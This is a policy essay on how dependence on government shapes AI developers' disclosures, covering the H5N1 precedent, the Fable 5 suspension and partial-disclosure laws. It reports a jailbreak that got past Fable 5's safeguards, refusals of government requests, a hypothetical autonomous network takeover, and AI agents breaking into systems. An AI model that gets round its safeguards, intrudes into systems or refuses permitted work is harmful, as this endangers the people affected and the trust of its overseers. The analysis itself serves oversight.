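In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human infection. The natural virus did not spread easily between people, but by January 2012 it had killed 340 of the 577 people with laboratory-confirmed infections, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Some scientists thought the true death rate was much lower than this 59%, because tests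 missed people with mild infections.

The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended removing the information others would need to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It judged that the benefits for vaccines, treatments and bird monitoring did not justify the risk. The board had no legal power to change the papers or stop their publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes.

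In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva backed full publication of the H5N1 studies. Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the US infectious disease institute, did not support that decision, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*. The US government then asked the board to review revised versions of the papers. In March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific review, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012).

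The board reversed its position partly because of new evidence on whether publication would help someone misuse the research. It said that additional information had changed its calculation and that the data did not seem to enable immediate misuse, according to MDedge. Fouchier had explained in February that his virus was less transmissible and less deadly than early press reports had suggested. The board had therefore reached a unanimous view on incomplete information and changed it within four months. A classified AI finding might never be reconsidered in this way. The Geneva meeting was possible because everyone knew that the experiments had succeeded and disagreed only over the details.

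The reversal was disputed, though. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that the agenda "was not designed to promote a balanced reconsideration". Another of the six, David Relman, told CTV News that the letter raised legitimate issues that deserved serious attention. If they were right, the case shows that a review can lean towards openness as well as towards secrecy.

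The board's December plan also needed someone to send the redacted details to scientists and health officials who could use them to watch for dangerous mutations. Ken Berns, a board member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for this and that no agency was willing to take it on. Without such a mechanism, redaction would have kept the details from the people monitoring outbreaks as well as from potential attackers. The June 2026 order creates a partial equivalent for AI by giving trusted partners early access to a model, but it does not require anyone to send the test results to the hospitals, foreign governments and independent researchers outside the scheme.

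## How dependence on the government affects what developers disclose and release

The biosecurity board could only advise scientists on what to leave out. Officials who want something from an AI developer have more leverage, because they buy its models, can restrict its exports and have a say in who its first customers are. *Dependence on the state* is a developer's exposure to decisions like these. It can change what a developer publishes even if no official asks.

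Suppose the developer of model M has a finding that would annoy officials. Publishing it would be worth $5 million to the company, mostly in reputation. The company sees a 2% chance that officials would respond by suspending M, at a cost of $300 million. The expected loss is $6 million, so it stays silent. In general, if publication is worth b, the chance of a hostile reaction is p and the reaction would cost L, the company publishes only if

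$$b > pL.$$

Nobody has made a threat, and a FOIA request would turn up nothing. If the company can cut p, the probability of the loss, to 0.5% by showing officials the finding first, its expected loss falls to $1.5 million. It then publishes, but only after officials have had a chance to ask for changes. Dependence on the government can therefore lead a company either to withhold a finding or to tell the state before the public.

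### Five channels

| Channel | What officials decide | Pressure on disclosure | Pressure on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Which models agencies buy, and on what terms | Overstate capability, understate unreliability | Hasten it |
| Permission to release or export | Who may use a model, and where | Understate risk in public, tell officials early | Delay or restrict it |
| Choice of early customers | Who gets a model first | Delay detailed results until general release | Restrict it at first |
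| Clearances and test access | Who sees classified tasks and gets expert help | Delay or omit findings that touch on secrets | Little direct effect |
| Threat of penalties | Exclusion from contracts or markets | Avoid embarrassing officials | Whichever way officials want |

A company that sells to the Pentagon wants M to look powerful, so it will advertise the 26 successes out of 40 and may not mention the ten attempts. It also wants M to look dependable, which gives it a reason to say little about errors.

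The government's control over release matters most just before a launch, when the developer has paid to build the model but earned nothing from it. An alarming test result could delay the launch and cost weeks of sales, so the developer may play down the risk or postpone the most worrying test. But a problem that emerges after launch could hurt the developer more than a delay, so it also has a reason to be frank with officials in private.

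Early customers learn a lot about a model by using it, but they are unlikely to complain in public about what they find because they want to keep their access. Access for testing creates a similar dependence between developers and agencies. Anthropic needed the NNSA's help to judge answers about nuclear weapons, and a developer that wants such help has to accept the agency's limits on publication.

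Research funding and critical infrastructure programmes also give the government leverage, according to Campus Technology, which warns that leading developers may have little commercial choice but to join the "voluntary" testing framework. It also notes that the administration has not confirmed any link between the framework and federal money. Whether these pressures change what developers do depends on the case.

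### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Defense Department began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). By early 2026, the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to agree, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), but the deadline passed without a deal.

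On February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Hegseth told every federal agency to give up Anthropic's products for good, barred defence contractors from dealing with the company even on non-military work, and designated it a national security risk to the supply chain. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes these actions in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The designation rested on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

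The Pentagon said it feared Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. Anthropic said officials were punishing it for opposing them in public. In August, Judge Rita Lin accepted Anthropic's explanation in the California case. She called the government's record "slim" and found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising them, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

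The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" manipulation of Claude. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in California, but held that the statute before it did not require a bad motive on Anthropic's part. The majority also rejected the company's free speech claim.

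The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they apply different laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only once. Contractors still can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

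Anthropic's clash with the government over limits on use almost certainly led to the penalty. It is disputed whether officials were also punishing criticism, but a judge who had read the government's own record concluded that they were. There is much weaker evidence that the dispute changed what Anthropic disclosed about its models. No public document shows that the company withheld a capability finding because of the dispute, and it kept criticising the government in public.

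The appeals court's reasoning could still affect disclosure by other developers. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it objects to. It also cited occasions when the model had supposedly refused government requests, although Anthropic later resolved them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The ruling gives companies that hope to sell to the Pentagon a reason to write less in their system cards about what their models refuse to do. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the statute to mean that a company that is open about the limits it enforces is not a supply chain risk, ABC News reports. If her view prevails on rehearing, companies will have much less reason to be vague.

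### Who suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on June 9, 2026. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive work. That first restriction on Mythos 5 was the company's own choice. The government's restrictions began three days later:

| Date (2026) | What the government did | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
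|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Required a licence for access by any foreign person | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 requirement | Still off | Back for approved US organisations |
| June 30 | Lifted the controls on both | Back the next day | Talks continue on wider access |

Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the June 12 letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). It was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably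 check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everybody.

Strictly speaking, the government ordered a restriction on foreigners, and Anthropic carried out the worldwide shutdown to comply. But officials may have wanted the broader result. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company who said officials first phoned to ask it to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes and gave no details. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked for a voluntary withdrawal, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

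Lutnick relied on two provisions of export law rather than the June order on frontier models, which gives officials no power to block a release. One provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows a licence requirement when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found the second provision hard to reconcile with a rule that covered every foreigner, including Canadians. The department had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that it may not already have had that power. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued, partly on this ground.

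Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific reason. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. An unnamed senior official told FOX Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls and that the experience had damaged trust. Officials also claimed that Anthropic had described Amodei as unreachable at a wellness retreat. People close to the company denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

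The government's order clearly caused the suspension, but the public evidence that the order was further retaliation for the Pentagon dispute is weak. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* notes how soon the controls followed the dispute. The timing is suggestive, and the lack of published criteria, which Woodward and Rogoyski stress, makes the suspicion hard to dispel. However, a different department imposed the controls, acting on a report from another company, and lifted them after 18 days, while the Pentagon kept its designation in place. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit a new model that same month, although OpenAI had no such dispute.

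### What the suspension did to disclosure

On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the technique had identified a few known, minor software flaws. Eighteen days later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic wrote the first statement within hours and may not have known about this more alarming result, but the omission is what one would expect from a company trying to get its product back on sale.

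The later post was much more informative. Anthropic reported that every model it had tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, and named eight of them, five of its own and three from other developers. This made Fable 5 look less dangerous, but readers could also learn from it that weaker models, which the government had left on the market, could do what had alarmed officials. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and admitted that the classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

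Officials had told FOX Business that the technique, which five other companies had also found, opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Anthropic called the same behaviour routine defensive work. Outsiders can't tell who was right, because neither side published Amazon's report. CAISI could have helped, since its researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change. The public knows their opinion, which favoured Anthropic, only because the company announced that they had found both versions "extraordinarily strong". The announcement came three weeks after officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. If CAISI did think the original safeguards were that strong, it disagreed with its own department's decision to suspend the model.

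Anthropic then also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier, assign staff to work beside government testers, provide computing power for government research and notify officials of serious jailbreaks. It would also show officials its *threat intelligence reports*, which describe how people misuse Claude, before publishing them. This last promise affects disclosure most directly because it gives officials time to ask for changes, though no right to make them. Anthropic might find such requests hard to refuse after losing its best product for 18 days.

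The evidence that dependence on the government led Anthropic to make these promises is moderately strong, since they came in the announcement that the models would return. But Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and it said that some of the commitments reflected that earlier work. It had also spent ten weeks helping officials develop the approach in the June order. Bove suggests another motive. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale.

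The government continued to influence releases after the export controls were lifted. On June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with it on which further partners could use Mythos 5. Lutnick, meanwhile, wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order stating that it created no licensing requirement.

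### OpenAI and staged release

On June 26, two weeks into Anthropic's suspension, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* explained that the company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that officials then asked for the limited start. General release followed on July 9.

The government's request for a limited release is well documented because OpenAI announced it. The company did not give the government's reasons, and described the limited release as a short-term step and the best path to wider availability. The request probably changed the release, because OpenAI had planned to give broad access and objected in the same announcement to making this kind of process "the long-term default". Still, OpenAI might have staggered the launch anyway, as Anthropic had done with Mythos. Anthropic's suspension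 may have made OpenAI more willing to agree, but this is a guess, though a reasonable one, based on timing. Dependence on the government therefore probably delayed broad access, but it did not stop OpenAI from disclosing the request.

GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. CBS News reported that when Altman mentioned the government's review of the model, he also told Axios that he expected close work with the American and British safety institutes to become more important. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, named Astra the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the company's own risk policy. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

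This time the public record contains no government request or order, and OpenAI's risk policy is enough to explain the limits. Officials could have asked for them during the review, and the companies would not have to disclose that, but there is no evidence that officials did. The case that the state shaped Astra's release is therefore much weaker than it is for GPT-5.6, even though the two releases look similar from outside. UK AISI later published some of its own results on Astra, but the only public information from the American review is Altman's description of it as "productive".

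Woodward and Rogoyski mention reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. The 28 messages about trusted partners in the government's index support the claim that officials took part in the selection, but don't show how often officials rejected a customer the developer wanted.

### A director removed after days

In April 2026, while Anthropic was fighting its designation in court, the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days after he took the post. Some officials thought the request stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times.

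The resignation request is the only state action here, and the Journal's article gives no official reason for it. The reason could have been a conflict of interest rather than the feud. The centre tests Anthropic's models, so its director's recent work there was a legitimate concern, and rival developers might not have trusted him with their models. But the White House could have dealt with that concern before he started, or by having him stand aside from decisions on Anthropic. The suddenness of the request fits a political decision better than a careful review of conflicts of interest. The feud is a plausible cause but an unproven one, because the officials who blamed it were anonymous and were giving an opinion.

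Testers who saw a colleague lose his job, apparently over his connection to a company, could conclude that it is risky to report that an out-of-favour company's safeguards work well, even if he lost it for another reason. They might also hesitate to report a serious weakness in a model from a company the president likes. CAISI's reported praise for Fable 5 is some evidence that its staff resisted the first of these pressures. But the praise became public only after the administration had decided to let the model return, when the finding suited everyone.

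### How developers influence the testers

Developers also influenced the rules for their own examination. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the government's framework and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's summary of a Politico report. The White House agreed to their request that officials not interfere with *A/B testing*, in which a company gives two versions of a product to different groups and compares the results.

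The exception may be technically sensible, because developers run such comparisons constantly and a 30-day review of each one would stop their work. But A/B tests often use real customers, so unless the framework limits them, some members of the public could use a version of a covered model before officials finish reviewing it. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the exception allows this, and only the framework's text could settle it. Smaller developers and customers, who took no part in these discussions, can't check what the three companies obtained.

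After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A common scale would have been useful in June, when officials and the company were using the same word for different things. It would also have favoured Anthropic, because according to the company, weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so the jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion. As ordinary models improve, the same jailbreak adds less to what is already available, so its score on that criterion falls even if the damage it could do stays the same.

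OpenAI's lobbying seems to be evidence that developers don't simply prefer secrecy. If they did, they should have welcomed the order that stopped CAISI from publishing. Instead, companies including OpenAI spoke to administration officials about preserving the centre's power. OpenAI also published a policy blueprint in June that called for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's tests to reporters, according to Hindustan Times.

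OpenAI had reasons to lobby for CAISI that had little to do with openness. It had known CAISI since the Biden years, while security agencies might judge a model too risky and delay its launch. By June 2026, CAISI had also gone about 18 months without publishing an evaluation of an American model, so in practice it embarrassed Chinese competitors and kept quiet about OpenAI. The lobbying shows that OpenAI preferred a familiar, civilian examiner with published work to a secret one, but not whether it would have been as supportive if that work had included Astra.

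Even on the day of the suspension, Anthropic wrote in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. Such a law would bind the company more tightly and could cost it money, but it would also have protected Anthropic from the 5:21 p.m. letter, which gave no details.

### Does control of the evidence distort it?

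The cases suggest a general argument for distrusting what the public hears about AI models. Developers and officials control access to the evidence about a model and have an interest in the model's release. People in that position will make the evidence look better than it is, so the public record makes models seem safer than they are.

Developers and officials control the evidence about a model before its launch, but that control weakens quickly afterwards. Anthropic said that government, British and private testers had joined its own staff in attacking Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before it went on sale. Amazon's report reached the government within three days of the launch. Outsiders can't test what a model does with its safeguards off, so developers and officials keep most of their control over that evidence.

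The claim about interests fits developers fairly well, but not the government in June, which took one model off the market and slowed the release of another. Officials also disagreed with each other. According to the Journal, White House adviser David Sacks warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment, while Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to give security more weight. An official who wants to restrict a model has a reason to exaggerate its dangers, so interests can lead people to overstate dangers as well as understate them.

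Disagreement between the state and a developer can even help the public, because each side then has a reason to publish what the other would leave out. The dispute over Fable 5 produced a dated account of events, a comparison with eight other models and a measured success rate for the repair, whereas the friendly review of Astra produced only a one-word description. Both sides lose that reason to publish once they settle, so Anthropic's truce with the administration may leave the public less informed than the dispute did, at least in this respect.

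Developers have disclosed incidents against their interest, which is the main evidence that they don't hide bad news. Anthropic revealed in November 2025 that spies had used its coding agent. In September 2026 it reported shutting down several efforts by scientists whose research with Claude might have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News. OpenAI published a long report on its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and Meta said in August that its AI had hacked another company.

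Several of these counterexamples are weaker than they look. The victim of a break-in may go public first, so the developer gives up less by admitting it. A developer that reports foiled misuse also advertises that its safeguards work. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some warnings about dangerous models serve as publicity, since a company that depends on investors' confidence benefits when its model sounds powerful. The most convincing admissions are mundane ones, such as Anthropic's disclosure that its new classifier interrupts more ordinary programming, which outsiders would not have known for some time and which gave investors no reason to be impressed.

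None of the 2026 cases documents a developer hiding a capability it knew was dangerous to please or placate the government, which is what the argument predicts. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company can stay silent out of dependence without leaving a record. In the nearest case, OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in after its security staff had recorded it. During that time, the company launched Astra and Altman praised the government's review. OpenAI's search through its old test and training runs may fully explain the delay, and no public evidence connects it to the launch. But American customers and officials were deciding how far to trust OpenAI's newest model during those weeks, before the company had told Australia what an earlier agent had done.

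## Ways to inform the public without exposing sensitive details

In *partial disclosure*, officials and developers release some parts of a finding and acknowledge that others exist. Selective publication omits that acknowledgement, so readers don't know that anything is missing.

Suppose government testers turn off M's safeguards and let it attack a copy of a corporate network with 20 machines. In 6 of 10 attempts, M takes over the whole network without human help. On the way it exploits a previously unknown flaw in a login program that thousands of companies use. Six forms of partial disclosure could apply:

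| Form | What the public gets | Who can check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary with a classified annex | Existence, score, outline of the method | Anyone cleared to read the annex | Its authors soften the wording |
| Notice | News of a test, or of a withheld result | Whoever holds the result | Readers guess the rest |
| Publication after a fixed delay | Most layers, later | Outside researchers, once the delay ends | Officials extend the delay, or the news comes too late |
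| Briefing to a congressional committee | Nothing directly | Members and cleared staff | Members can't repeat what they heard |
| Cleared independent evaluator | An outside opinion | The evaluator | The evaluator needs the agency's goodwill |
| Protected channel for employees | Nothing directly | An inspector general or a committee | The recipient does nothing |

### Summaries with a classified annex

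A short, useful summary of this finding could state that M succeeded in six of ten attempts, with the safeguards off and no human help, and describe the tools and computing budget in general terms. The annex would hold the network's layout, the transcripts and the login flaw. The summary should include the number of attempts because ten is a small sample. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

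Officials could instead write that M "showed some ability to assist with network intrusions", which would be true but badly misleading. Only someone who had read the annex would notice, and they would need a reason to object. The Senate Intelligence Committee had both access and a motive when it investigated the CIA's treatment of prisoners. It wrote its own summary of about 500 pages and argued with the agency for months over what to black out. The summary was released in December 2014, while the full report of more than 6,700 pages stayed classified. No comparable reviewer was involved when the intelligence agencies summarised their own handling of software flaws in 2023, and they left out how many flaws they had withheld.

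### Notices and the encryption warnings of December 2026

Officials can announce that they have tested a model while revealing almost nothing about it. They can also announce that they are withholding a result, which shows that the developer did not choose to stay silent. But the second announcement hints at danger unless officials also make it when results are unremarkable.

On December 2, 2026, the US government issued something close to a notice of a withheld result. The NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. They said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA called the danger "significant" and told operators of classified and military networks to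 speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. An official declined to name the companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

Both messages can be true, but the difference between them was easy to miss. The NSA warned that foreign intelligence services already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so a military secret that has to last 20 years may be at risk today even if nobody can decrypt it yet. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

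People looked for clues in what the government did publish. The NSA's guidance told network operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. Sen points out in *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* that the guidance did not claim anyone had weakened these methods. None of them had been approved for the networks the guidance covered, so a method's appearance on the list is little evidence that it had been weakened. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, posted a single statement late on December 3 that named no algorithms. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that the public had to rely on small clues.

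Three days after the first announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are also unrelated to papers Anthropic had just published on lattices, mathematical structures used in some newer encryption. Both companies planned to move their systems to the NIST standards by mid-2027. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

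The joint statement helped mostly by ruling out flaws in the new encryption standards. A bank about to adopt them needs to know this, and telling it doesn't help an attacker. Officials had implied as much by recommending the standards, but people who had just read about Anthropic's papers could reasonably have doubted it. The decision to withhold the dates is harder to assess. The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses promptly, but without the dates, outsiders can't tell whether that meant two days or two months.

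By contrast, Anthropic reportedly showed its lattice results to the government and to a review group of outside cryptographers, then published them. This approach suited a theoretical result that, by the company's account, had no practical consequences for today's systems, but it would have been reckless for a working attack.

### Publication after a fixed delay

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, gives a program's maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker misses that deadline, the team normally publishes the details. If the maker meets it, the team waits until 30 days after the fix so that users have time to install it. Since July 2025 the team has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires. The public therefore knows from the start that something is wrong, roughly where, and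 when it will learn more. Readers of the December encryption warnings knew only that something was wrong.

Each layer of information about M could have its own release date. The score could come out when M goes on sale or six months after the test, whichever is earlier, since open-weight models have recently caught up with leading models in four to seven months. The login flaw could be disclosed once it is repaired, and the tasks once the testers stop using them. With a fixed date, release becomes the default, and an official who wants more secrecy must ask for it.

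Delayed disclosure fails if officials can secretly extend the delay, or if only they know the date it began. Even a short delay can be too long. Pistillo and Stix record that OpenAI made GPT-4o available on May 14, 2024, and published its system card on August 8. Customers used the model without the card for 86 days.

### Overseers who can't repeat what they learn

A closed briefing lets elected representatives question officials about M without telling anyone else what it can do. But it informs the public only if the representatives can act on what they hear. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government secretly interpreted its surveillance powers, but he could not disclose the interpretation. Most people learned that the NSA was collecting their phone records in bulk two years later, through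 a leak.

The Senate committee can vote to publish classified material, though if the president objects, the decision can go to the full Senate. Members can also demand a better public summary, hold up funds or change the law. A committee's majority controls its subpoenas, so the Democrats' victories in November 2026 could make briefings more demanding. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a new cross-party AI caucus in the House plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence services to assess the causes of AI incidents. Its assessments could be fast, but a caucus has no subpoena power and will learn only what its contacts are willing and allowed to share.

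A cleared evaluator from outside the government can say more than a committee member if publishing an opinion is part of the job. In 2016, for example, David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, examined about 60 secret case studies with a small cleared team. He concluded publicly that the agencies had proved their need for three of four bulk surveillance powers but not yet for the fourth. Readers could not check the case studies, but they learned that someone outside the agencies had read them and disagreed on one point. An evaluator of M could similarly publish a judgment on whether the official summary was fair.

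In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) propose putting government auditors inside AI companies, with privileged access to security-relevant information, much as American nuclear regulators station resident inspectors at power plants. Such an auditor would see M's transcripts just as the company's engineers did. Officials would know more, but an auditor who reports only to an agency doesn't inform anyone else.

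The encryption case shows a drawback of giving experts secret access without the right to publish. As Soghoian understands it, the cryptographers who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access to the most significant event of their careers if they speak. He does not name them or quote an agreement, so this is hard to confirm. If he is right, the people best able to correct a misleading summary also have the most to lose by doing so.

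### Employees who know classified facts

Suppose a cleared engineer reads in a public summary that M needs human help to take over a network, but knows from the classified annex that it doesn't. She can't lawfully tell a newspaper. If she works for an intelligence agency or one of its contractors, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets her report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The agency's head then has 7 days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress.

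A false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity can count as an urgent concern. But it is unclear whether testing a company's AI model is an intelligence activity, and a misleading summary for the public might not count as a statement to Congress. A complaint that qualifies can also be held up before it reaches Congress. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence at first did not forward it to Congress, which received it only after a public dispute.

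California law protects AI developers' employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report dangers to a federal authority, the state attorney general or a manager. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. These protections would help an engineer who had only her company's results to report, but they could not authorise her to give a classified annex to state lawyers who lack clearances. The European Union's whistleblower rules, which cover breaches of the AI Act, also do not affect laws on classified information.

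A legal right is of little use to employees who don't know about it. In one scenario Wasil and colleagues use to test the government's readiness, worried employees at a leading developer don't know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, along with regular government interviews with developers' employees. Interviews are the more interesting idea, because answering a routine question is less risky for an employee than calling a hotline. OpenAI's warning to Services Australia went to an inbox for tips from the public, which suggests that recipients need some preparation too.

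### What state and European laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these ideas legal duties. It applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, by the time they release a new model, a report summarising their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Publishing that report 86 days after release, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, would now break the law.

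In California, state officials receive more information from large AI developers than the public does. These developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though from 2027 the office must publish an annual overview without names.

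The developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, and an investigator can later compare the published version with the full one.

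If M's developer had run the network test itself, it still might not have had to report the result. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and taking over one company's network may not meet that threshold. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so the law does not cover the Pentagon's own use of M. The law requires summaries of the developer's assessments but gives the public no right to the NSA's.

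New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's model and permits similar redactions. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 differs by requiring safety audits. California and New York require a developer to describe its tests but not to have an auditor confirm the description. An audit adds a check on the developer's account, but it helps the public only if the auditor's conclusions become public. In October 2026, California passed laws for validating AI auditors, which may make it easier to tell a serious audit from a superficial one.

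In the European Union, developers must report much more to officials. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the condition for high-impact capabilities, according to Pistillo and Stix. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Commission keeps a public list of these models, so in principle outsiders can at least learn which models are in this group.

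A July 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets out the details. A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a full report on the model and its risks when it puts the model on the market. The signatory publishes a summary only to the extent that the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office could therefore receive M's full score while the public sees only a sentence about "advanced cyber capabilities". The act bars officials from disclosing trade secrets and other confidential information.

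The code lets a developer redact its report to the AI Office where national security laws require it, so an American decision to classify the network finding could keep it from European regulators too. The act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

The main federal commitment to outside checking is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest.

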